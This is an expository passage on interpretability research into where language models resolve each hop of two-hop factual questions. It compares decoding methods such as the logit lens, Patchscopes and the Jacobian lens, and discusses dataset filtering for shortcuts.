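# Where language models resolve each step of a two-hop factual question

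## Two-hop queries and where in a model they can be worked out

A two-hop factual question takes two facts to answer, and the answer to one of them is the subject of the other. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A person completing it works out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then recalls that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The prompt never mentions Lennon. Large language models can complete many prompts of this kind without writing down any intermediate step, and researchers have been trying to establish what happens inside the network when they do. Much of that work tries to find at which word of the prompt, and how deep in the network, Lennon and Ono are each first represented.

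Where a model resolves each step matters for correcting its facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that if a model has memorised the answers to composite questions instead of chaining facts to reach them, correcting a single fact will never correct the answers that depend on it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning (further training) on a changed fact, a model stated the new fact, but the second step of a two-hop question still read the old entity. Repairing this requires knowing where in the model that reading happens.

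### Two linked facts

Most of this literature writes a fact as a triple (e, r, e′): an entity, a relation, and the entity that the relation leads to. A two-hop query chains two triples that share an entity,

$$(e_1, r_1, e_2), \qquad (e_2, r_2, e_3),$$

and asks for $e_3$ while giving only $e_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$. For the prompt above, the triples are (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Imagine, where the chain starts, is the source entity. John Lennon is the bridge entity, and Yoko Ono is the final attribute. The step from source entity to bridge entity is the first hop, and the step from bridge entity to final attribute is the second hop.

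One can also treat each relation as a function and write the query as $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, here spouse(performer(Imagine)). That works only if the relation has a single value or one that is much better known than the others, and Yang and colleagues chose their facts accordingly. (Plenty of people have recorded "Imagine".)

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives another common example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes it with Austin. The triples are (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin), so Texas is the bridge entity.

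In both prompts, English word order puts the second hop's relation (spouse, capital) first, then the first hop's relation, and the source entity last. The model therefore processes the second hop's relation before it can identify the bridge entity that the relation applies to.

A right answer does not prove that the model took two steps. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" may have appeared together so often in the training text that the model produces her name without going through Lennon. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write the task as g(f(x)) and treat as open the question of whether models that solve compositional tasks do so by compositional mechanisms. Biran and colleagues guard against shortcuts by discarding prompts that a model still answers correctly when part of the prompt is removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues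 found both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut running alongside it.

### The grid of tokens and layers

The models in these studies are transformers that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, but in the two examples each word can be counted as one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA 2 7B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and LLaMA 3 70B has 80.

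Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe a model's computation as a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds the vector for one token after one layer. This vector is the state, also called the hidden state, the hidden representation or the residual stream. When researchers ask where a model resolves a hop, they are looking for a cell in this grid or, more often, a token and a range of layers.

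Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $l$. Every layer changes the state by adding to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention sublayer, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons. The MLP uses only the state of token $i$ and changes only that state. Attention forms a weighted mix of information from the states of several tokens, and only attention carries information from one column of the grid to another. Any influence "Imagine" has on what happens at "is" must therefore pass through attention at some layer.

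*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the state as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, because each layer adds its update to the state. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. A state halfway up the stack can therefore hold many things at once in different directions of the same vector, such as the word itself, traces of earlier words and facts about an entity, so it is hard to say what the state "contains".

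Attention in these models runs in one direction only. For token $i$ it draws on the states of tokens 1 to $i$ and gives zero weight to everything later:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

### What the attention rule settles

These equations alone restrict where a model can resolve each hop. At layer 0, a token's state depends only on that token and its position. If every state after layer $l-1$ depends only on tokens up to its own position in the prompt, the same holds after layer $l$. So at every layer, the state at token $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens.

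Compare "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is". The two prompts agree for six tokens. Every state in those six columns is therefore identical, number for number, in the two runs, and no method of analysis could tell from them whether the bridge entity is John Lennon or Michael Jackson. The bridge entity cannot form before its description is complete. The last token of the phrase that describes it is the description end: "Imagine" in one example, "Dallas" in the other. (Biran and colleagues label this token $t_1$.)

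The argument rules out identification but not guessing. For example, a state at "performer" may already favour famous musicians. A description may also be effectively complete slightly before its final token, when the first tokens of a long title make the rest predictable or the last token is just a closing quotation mark.

For the final attribute the constraint comes from the other end of the grid. The model makes its prediction from one state only, that of the last token $N$ after the last layer $L$:

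$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\delta(h_N^{(L)})\right)$$

Here $\delta$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model's top prediction is Yoko Ono, this state must give the first token of her name the highest score. The final attribute must therefore be present at the last token of the prompt, the answer position ("is" in both examples), by the last layer. This requirement doesn't determine when the attribute gets there, or whether the model worked it out at the answer position or worked it out in another column and then moved it.

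Within these limits, the model could work out the hops in several places. By the time it processes "Imagine", it has processed "spouse" and "performer", so it could complete both hops there and pass Yoko Ono to "is". It could also complete only the first hop there, pass on John Lennon, and complete the second at the answer position. Or attention at "is" could gather "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" separately, and the model could complete both hops there. A prompt that gives the source entity first and the relations afterwards allows fewer options, because the second hop's relation comes only after the end of the description. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the expected pattern in a model of such symbolic chains: by layer 5 the bridge entity has a high probability at the first relation's token, and above layer 5 the answer's probability rises at the second relation's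 token.

In these equations, attention in layer $l$ works on states from layer $l-1$, so information that forms at "Imagine" in layer 10 reaches "is" in layer 11 at the earliest. If the second hop takes place at the answer position and starts from a bridge entity that formed at the end of the description, it must happen in higher layers than the first hop and use the facts stored there. The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that a fact about Lennon's marriage is stored in those layers.

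### From single facts to chains

Research on two-hop queries grew out of research on how models recall single facts. Meng and colleagues studied where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle in Seattle. They ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single state from the normal run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

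Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Late-layer states at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model's prediction is read from there. The importance of the subject's last token was a new finding. The effect at that token came mostly from the MLPs, whose restored contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention.

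Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the information from there to the prediction in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. On prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), they blocked the last token's attention to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, at lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

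Geva and colleagues took the state of the subject's last token at the moment of transfer and translated it into the model's vocabulary. Close to half of the 50 top-ranked words were related to the subject, such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" for Iron Man. They call this build-up "enrichment". Switching off the early MLPs reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

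The last step is extraction, in which attention at the end of the prompt picks out the attribute that the relation specifies. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the update from at least one attention sublayer had the eventual answer as its top word. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was doing more than copying the top-ranked word from there. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are imperfect, since translation into the vocabulary is only approximate, especially in early layers, and information can pass to a neighbouring token in layers before those where an experimenter blocks it.

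Later work with a different method supports the same broad picture. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that information about the entity is at the entity's token from the start and reaches the end of the prompt late. The study took pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities and moved a state from one prompt into the other. In early and middle layers, moving the state at the entity's token transferred the entity in 90–100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for the final token. In late layers, the rate rose to 88–97% for the final token and fell to 2–4% for the entity's token.

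Yang and colleagues extended the question to two hops with 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds, such as "the mother of the singer of a song". They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of its description, partly because the single-fact studies had found so much at the last token of a subject's name. They found substantial evidence that LLaMA 2 models recall the bridge entity there, but only moderate evidence that the models then use it, and both varied widely across kinds of prompt. Biran and colleagues then asked at which token and layer each hop happens, and their answer has become the standard account.

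### The three-stage account

According to that account, the first hop happens in the early layers at the end of the description, where the state at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the answer position. The second hop happens there in the late layers, where the state at "is" comes to encode Yoko Ono.

| Layers | At "Imagine" (description end) | At "is" (answer position) |
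|---|---|---|
| Late | Has already passed on what later tokens need | Yoko Ono forms |
| Middle | Holds John Lennon | Receives information about John Lennon |
| Early | John Lennon forms | Holds neither name yet |

This is close to running the single-fact mechanism twice, with the enriched "Imagine" standing in for a subject that the prompt never names. Biran and colleagues began with the hypothesis that the model uses the same knowledge-extraction mechanism once for each hop.

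Measurements could contradict this hypothesis at several points. If it is correct, John Lennon should appear at "Imagine" in a lower layer than Yoko Ono appears at "is". Replacing Lennon at "Imagine" should change the answer only in early layers. Cutting the attention from "is" to "Imagine" should disrupt the answer most in the layers between.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, call the general version the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis and write it as a recursion, $e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i)$, in which a subset of the layers implements each function $F_i$. They argue that the hypothesis fails for chains of three and four hops, but they did not find the order reversed in two-hop queries. Biran and colleagues describe one prominent pathway and think that others most likely exist.

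### Readable, used and computed

Much of the disagreement over this account arises because "the model resolves the first hop here" can mean several things. An entity is *readable* in a state if some decoding method recovers it from that state. It is *used* there if replacing it in the state changes the model's answer in the predicted way. For example, replacing Texas with California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. It is *computed* there if the layers at that token produced the bridge entity from the source entity and the relation, rather than receiving it from another token.

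An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose that in the Dallas prompt, the MLPs at "Dallas" produce Texas in layer 8, attention moves Texas to "is" in layer 14, and the model produces Austin there in layer 20. Another attention head then copies Texas to "is" again in layer 22, but nothing afterward depends on that copy.

After layer 8, Texas is readable at the "Dallas" token, and the model both computes it there and uses it. After layer 14, Texas is also readable and used at the "is" token, but the model computed it at another token. The extra copy from layer 22 is readable but neither used nor computed there. A decoder returns Texas from that copy, but the model still answers Austin when an experimenter overwrites it with California.

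Replacing the whole hidden state at "Dallas" with the one for "Oakland" at layer 0 makes the model answer Sacramento. Swapping Texas for California would give the same answer, but the model has not yet represented either of them at layer 0, so the replacement only changes which city the question is about. A successful swap of a whole hidden state therefore shows that something in it matters, but showing that this is the bridge entity takes further controls.

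Real models, too, can use a fact at a different token from the one where it is decoded. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, prompts about the capital of the country where a given city lies. From layer 12 on, a simple decoder identified the country at the prompt's last token in 92–100% of cases. But replacing that token's entire state had no effect on the answer through layer 20, because the model was using the country at the city's token.

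Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar lag over the course of training in the Pythia models, across four families of tasks. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's states as input, could identify the relevant variable as early as training step 1,000. But pushing the state along the direction the probe found had no effect distinguishable from chance in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

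A decoder's failure to find an entity is also weak evidence that the entity is absent. Shalev Merin looked for a digit stated in arithmetic word problems at the problems' last token. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was present, with average accuracies of 0.79–0.88 in three of the four models and higher in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, had an accuracy of 0.12–0.27, where guessing gives 0.10. Partly because readability depends on the decoder as much as on the state, *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) locates bridge entities by moving a state into a different query and checking whether it keeps its meaning there.

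Computation is the hardest of the three to locate. Meng and colleagues partly located it for single facts. They restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the noised run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. The low-layer states had mattered only because MLPs in later layers processed them, which places the recall in the middle layers.

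For two-hop questions, *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for attention heads that contribute when the model has to infer the bridge entity but not when the prompt supplies it. In a Korean prompt asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, moving a state associated with such a head into another run made the model write "Australia". The head carries the bridge entity towards the answer, but the model must already have linked Laver to Australia by the layer where the head picks up that entity.

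## Reading the bridge entity at the end of its description

To find John Lennon in a model's hidden state at "Imagine", researchers need prompts that the model plausibly answers by first identifying Lennon, and a way to turn that state into words. Their choice of prompts and method affects which layer they report.

### Choosing the queries

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They picked the bridge entities first, favouring those with the most Wikidata entries. They then attached one fact leading to each bridge entity and one leading away from it, and used handwritten templates to turn each pair into a phrase. A model is more likely to know both facts when the entity is well documented, but this choice also means that the results describe famous people and places.

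Two filters then remove queries that a model can answer without following the chain. The first leaves the source entity out of the prompt. If a model still produces Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is", it is probably naming a popular answer. The second leaves out the first relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", to catch direct associations between the song and Ono. Biran and colleagues ran both filters separately for each model. For LLaMA 2 13B, the filters removed 11,048 queries, about 13%.

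They drew two much smaller sets from the rest. In the correct set, the model answers both the two-hop query and the first hop alone ("The performer of Imagine is"). In the incorrect set, it answers each hop alone but fails on the two-hop query. They sampled up to 100 queries for each type of bridge entity in the correct set and up to 50 in the incorrect set, so that no single type would dominate. For LLaMA 2 13B, the correct set had 554 queries and the incorrect set had 413.

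Most studies of this kind concentrate on correct answers, because if a model doesn't know who performed a song, the performer's absence from its states doesn't show where it would carry out the first hop. But this selection also discards useful cases. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, for the capitals of the states containing 46 U.S. cities, and it got 25 right. In most of its errors, there and on a similar set of world cities, it gave the state or country (Florida for Tampa) or repeated the city. A model that answers "Florida" has evidently completed the first hop, yet the item is dropped from the analysis. The remaining items are also likely to be the facts the model knows best, which it may recall in earlier layers than obscure ones.

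A correct answer can also come from a shortcut that the filters missed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) argue that Biran and colleagues overlooked associations between the source entity and the final attribute. That seems a little harsh, since the second filter targets these associations. But the filter can only catch those that still work when part of the prompt is missing.

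Their own dataset, SOCRATES, sets a stricter test. It keeps a query only if the source entity and the answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which stand in for the models' undisclosed training data. That leaves 7,232 queries. When they built a comparable dataset without these precautions, models appeared to combine known facts about three times as often. LLaMA 2 13B may therefore have produced some of its 554 correct answers without representing a bridge entity such as John Lennon, and no decoder could find one in those cases.

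### Three ways to turn a state into words

The simplest decoder borrows the model's own last step. After the final layer, the model rescales the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to a state from an earlier layer:

$$p_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(l)})\right)$$

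The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If "John" ranks near the top for the state of "Imagine" after layer 10, the bridge entity counts as readable at that token and layer.

The logit lens needs no training and takes very little compute. But it assumes that layer 10 represents "John" in the same direction that the output step uses to produce "John". *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of such projections drops substantially in early layers. Also, at "Imagine", the end of the description, the model is predicting the next word, which in this prompt is "is". It therefore need not be preparing to output "John" there, even if it has already identified Lennon.

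Patchscopes, the method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced, makes the model describe its own state. The researcher runs the original prompt and saves $h_i^{(l)}$. Then the researcher starts a second run on a different prompt and, at token $i^*$ and layer $l^*$, overwrites the state there:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{(l^*)} \leftarrow f\left(h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The bar marks states of the second run, and $f$ is a transformation that can leave the state unchanged. The model then runs its remaining layers and generates text. If the researcher inserts the unchanged state after the last layer, only the output step remains, and the method reduces to the logit lens.

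For the second prompt, Biran and colleagues used a list of names with short descriptions. It starts with "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues with Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the state from "Imagine". If that state encodes John Lennon, the model should continue the pattern with his name and a short description. They inserted the state from each layer of the first run into each layer of the second, and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a source layer as a success if at least one continuation was about the bridge entity, so each source layer in a 40-layer model had about 120 chances to succeed.

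Patchscopes can return a whole name rather than a single token. Because the second prompt doesn't contain the original question, nothing more from that question can enter the state after the transfer. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers of the second run can add information that the state lacked. Suppose an early state at "Imagine" represents only the song. The second run could add that John Lennon recorded it, even though the first run had not yet retrieved Lennon. A continuation that opens with Lennon's name is therefore better evidence that the state represented him than one that describes the song and mentions him.

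The method can nonetheless show how a model resolves an entity across layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and then of Alexander. The earlier descriptions were fluent but wrong, so a fluent description doesn't show that the model has resolved the entity.

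The model's learned associations can also affect the second run. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tested this with colours in four Llama and Qwen chat models. The first prompt gave an object one of its less typical colours, and the second asked the model to choose between that colour and the typical one. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) summarise the finding that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted state. The same could happen with "Imagine" and "John Lennon", which are also a familiar association.

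The newest of the three decoders is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It estimates which words a state tends to make the model produce now or later, whereas the logit lens treats every state as if the model were about to turn it into the next word.

To build it, one considers a small change to the state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final states of token $t$ and of every later token $t'$. If the change is small enough, its effect is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over tokens and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

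$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

They then insert it into the logit lens formula:

$$p_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,h_i^{(l)})\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Researchers average the Jacobian because one computed from the "Imagine" prompt alone would mix what the state generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses the state in this particular question. Each layer needs only one matrix, which is computed once and reused for every prompt.

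An older correction, the tuned lens, also gives each layer its own map, but trains it to match the model's final prediction, which makes it poor at finding bridge entities. On a two-step prompt where the bridge entity was Mars and the answer was red, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens also recovered the unstated intermediate concept most reliably in all six kinds of prompt they tested, although it beat the logit lens only modestly on factual two-hop prompts.

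### What Patchscopes recovers

In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues recovered the bridge entity from the end of its description in 49% of correctly answered queries. They first succeeded at layer 7.7 of 40 on average, a relative depth of 0.19. Across all six models and both the correct and incorrect sets, the success rate ranged from 41% to 78%. Almost all first successes in LLaMA 2 13B were in the early layers, as the standard account predicts.

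The successes form two clusters when plotted by source layer and target layer. In the first, the state comes from an early source layer. The bridge entity is not among the top tokens of the logit lens there, but the model can describe it when the state goes through more layers. In the second, the state comes from a late source layer, and decoding works almost only when the state is inserted after the final layer of the second run, where Patchscopes amounts to the logit lens. The same name can therefore be recovered at the same token in two different forms. With the logit lens alone, Biran and colleagues would have found mainly the late form, and the first hop might have looked like a late-layer process.

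In the other 51% of correct queries, Patchscopes doesn't find the bridge entity at the end of its description. Biran and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because decoding is only approximate. The answer position gives a rough estimate of how much Patchscopes misses, since the final attribute must be present there by the last layer if the model answers correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes finds it there in 71% of correct cases. If it missed bridge entities at the same rate, the state at "Imagine" would encode the bridge entity in about 69% of correct cases, and decoding errors would account for roughly two-fifths of the failures. The rest could be shortcuts or queries in which the bridge entity forms at some other token. This estimate is only an indication, because the two miss rates may differ.

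Evidence from queries with fewer shortcuts is consistent with the main result. In the SOCRATES study, Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, again at the last token of the description. They recovered the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, such as the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

This matches how well models answer the two kinds of question. Among queries for which GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 84.5% correctly if the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% if it was a year. (The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 82.6% and 6.7%.) The match is some evidence that answering correctly is related to whether the bridge entity can be read at the end of its description. But the comparison covers only two types of entity, and years may also be harder for a model to describe than countries.

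### How the lens changes the layer

Zahedi and colleagues compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the same hidden states in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. One set of prompts had the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a second set covered world cities and their countries. For each question the model answered correctly, they recorded the first layer at which the bridge entity was among each lens's top five words at the city token.

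| Bridge entity | Correct answers | Median first layer, Jacobian lens | Median first layer, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. state | 25 of 46 | 7 | 22 |
| Country | 30 of 51 | 15 | 24 |

For the U.S. cities, the Jacobian lens places the state at a relative depth of 0.21, while the logit lens places it at 0.65 with the same model, prompts and states. The first hop therefore seems to happen early when measured with the Jacobian lens, but well into the upper half of the model when measured with the logit lens.

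The formulas explain the gap. Apart from rescaling, the logit lens scores a word $w$ by how far the state points along $u_w$, the word's row in the output matrix. The Jacobian lens uses a different direction for the same word:

$$\text{logit lens: } u_w \cdot h_i^{(l)} \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } (J_l^{\top}u_w) \cdot h_i^{(l)}$$

Zahedi and colleagues compared the two lenses' directions for 203 words. The average cosine between them was 0.06 at layer 8, so the directions were almost perpendicular there. It rose to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. A state at layer 8 can therefore have a large component along the Jacobian lens's direction for "Texas" and almost none along the logit lens's direction.

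In their interpretation, the logit lens picks up what a token's state is about to predict as the next word, while the Jacobian lens also picks up what the state passes on to later tokens. The state at "Dallas" carries Texas mainly for later tokens to use. When the logit lens does find Texas there, it may partly be picking up ordinary next-word prediction, since "Dallas, Texas" is a common phrase and the model's top prediction after "Dallas" in this prompt is a comma.

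Even with a single lens, the layer where the first hop appears depends on the threshold. For the Dallas question, Texas is among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 6, but the top word remains "Dallas" until layer 28. Researchers usually display lens results as a heatmap that labels each hidden state with its top word. Such a heatmap would put the first hop 22 layers later than the top-five criterion does.

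A lens might list several states whenever a prompt asks about one, so a generous threshold needs a control. Zahedi and colleagues used a wrong state taken from another question in the set, such as California for Dallas. The wrong state never entered the top five of either lens at the city token, so the early readings of Texas are specific to the city.

This is especially important because the Jacobian lens may be unreliable at a layer as early as 7. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. They leave open whether those layers hold little that the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian, which has to span all the remaining layers, fails to pick it up. Layer 7 in Gemma may therefore be where the lens starts to work, and the state could have formed earlier.

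Patchscopes in LLaMA 2 13B and the Jacobian lens in Gemma are quite different decoders, but both show that the bridge entity can be readable in the first quarter of a model, at relative depths of 0.19 and 0.21. The closeness of these two numbers means little because the models, questions and success criteria differ. Even within Gemma, the country questions give 0.44.

### Names of more than one token

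Both lenses rank single tokens, so neither can return "John Lennon". At best they return "John", which could also refer to John Legend. Zahedi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only entities with one-token names, which excludes most people.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how name length affects the Jacobian lens, using 126 multi-hop prompts whose unstated intermediate concepts had names of one to four tokens. The lens often placed one-token concepts in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the names grew longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help. For photosynthesis, the lens recovered at best the fragment "phot". In a study that looked up whole names this way, the lens's difficulty with long names would make models seem to resolve short-named bridge entities more often.

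One remedy is to accept partial matches and correct for chance hits. *Silent Dissent* (2026) checks the first token of each substantial word in an entity's name, ignoring generic words such as "University", and keeps the best rank among them. For John Lennon, either "John" or the first token of "Lennon" can count. An entity counts as a hit if its best rank is within the top 100 of a vocabulary of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. Checking several tokens per name makes accidental hits more likely, so the study subtracts the hit rate of a control entity.

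Gong, Huang and Wang tried to recover the bridge entity's whole name with a method they call Concept Lens. Their example question is about the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The bridge entity is a black hole and the answer is the event horizon. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24, but that token could equally begin "black coffee". Adding the directions of "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

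Concept Lens first proposes candidate names. It takes highly ranked tokens from the Jacobian lens as possible beginnings, and the model completes each one with the original prompt in context. For example, the model might complete "Black" as "black hole".

The method then has to score each candidate against the state, for which it needs a direction for the whole phrase. It places the candidate $C$ in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The states in the sentence about France carry traces of $C$. Concept Lens subtracts the usual state $\mu_t$ at each of these tokens and takes a weighted average:

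$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right), \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

This vector belongs to the layer the states came from. For any other layer, the method searches for a vector whose effect on the final layer, according to the Jacobian lens, is as similar as possible to that of the original vector. It then scores each candidate by how closely its effect aligns with that of the state under study, and ranks the candidates together with ordinary vocabulary tokens.

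Gong and colleagues checked the derived directions on 500 single-token words, for which the Jacobian lens already has directions. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a direction from the pieces. In 98.0–99.8% of cases, the closest of the 500 known directions was that of the original word. Using only the first piece or the average of both pieces succeeded in at most 66.8% of cases.

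The full procedure did less well, placing the right entity in the top ten in an average of 36.6% of cases. This test used 2,400 prompts with multi-token bridge entities and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When Gong and colleagues added the right entity to the candidates by hand, the rate was 80.2–98.8%, depending on the model. The main difficulty was therefore proposing the right name rather than recognising it. Using R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that gives clearer readings in early layers, raised the full procedure's average to 54.5%.

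Two features of Concept Lens limit how well it can locate the first hop. The model has the whole question as input when it proposes candidates, so it may infer "black hole" from the text at that stage. Only the scoring step tests whether the original state represents it. A success at any layer in a band of middle layers also counts, so these percentages show how often a bridge entity is readable somewhere in the band, but not where it first becomes readable. Gong and colleagues also point out that a model may not represent the intermediate concept a question implies, so a failure may not be due to the decoder.

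### Averages over successes

The mean first layer of 7.7 for LLaMA 2 13B covers only the queries in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity, because the others have no first layer to average. Suppose the bridge entity formed at layer 20 in every query where Patchscopes didn't find it. The mean over all correct queries would be about 14. If it never formed in those queries, the overall mean would be undefined.

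A median can include the failed decodings if they are counted as later than the last layer, but it gives a usable number only if more than half of the decodings succeed. For LLaMA 2 13B, only 49% do. The success rate and the typical layer are therefore best read together. The bridge entity is readable at the end of the description in about half of the correctly answered queries, and in those it typically becomes readable about a fifth of the way up through the layers.

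Counting the first success also lowers the estimated layer. With about 120 attempts at each source layer, one lucky continuation at layer 3 makes layer 3 the result for that query, regardless of the results at layers 4 to 10. Requiring success at several consecutive layers would give a later and probably steadier estimate.

### Words that come from the prompt

Lenses also return words simply because the prompt contains them. Zahedi and colleagues found that when a prompt names a country, the Jacobian lens ranks it first or second at its own token from layer 1. This makes the lens's output misleading if the source entity's name includes the bridge entity. In a question about the capital of the state where the University of Washington is located, "Washington" would be readable almost immediately, even if the model had not resolved the first hop.

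Researchers deal with this when they choose their items. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lenses on intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. *Silent Dissent* removes any token that two entities in the same item share. SOCRATES leaves out questions whose bridge entity is obvious from the source entity's name.

A prompt can also suggest the bridge entity's category before it identifies the entity. In the Dallas question, the Jacobian lens's top word at "containing" is "Arizona" from layer 24 to layer 32, after "Florida" and "Maryland" in earlier layers. "Dallas" comes later in the prompt, so none of these words can be the result of the first hop. They are plausible continuations of a phrase about a state. If the question had been about Phoenix, "Arizona" would have looked like a bridge entity that formed before its description was complete.

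Associations with the source entity are harder to exclude. Geva and colleagues found that the state of a subject's last token comes to encode many related words, whichever attribute the prompt asks for. Texas might therefore be readable at "Dallas" even in a sentence that has nothing to do with states. The wrong-state control doesn't address this, because California has no special association with Dallas. Yang and colleagues' earlier study compared a description of the bridge entity with descriptions of other entities, and showed that recall depends on the description. To isolate the relation's effect, one could keep "Dallas", ask for something else, such as its mayor, and see whether Texas becomes harder to read. Even if Texas stayed just as readable, the model could still be using it to answer the original question. Zahedi and colleagues' edits suggest that Gemma does, because replacing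 Texas with California at the "Dallas" token changes its answer to Sacramento.

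## Testing at which token the bridge entity is used

When a lens returns Texas from a state, that state differs in some detectable way from the one a question about California would produce. The model's later layers may still not respond to the difference, because each attention head and MLP is sensitive to some directions of the state and ignores others. For a small change $\delta$ to the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, the score $z$ of the answer changes by about

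$$\Delta z \approx \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} \cdot \delta$$

A decoder can distinguish Texas from California if their hidden states differ consistently along any direction. The answer depends on that difference only if its gradient with respect to the hidden state also has a component along that direction.

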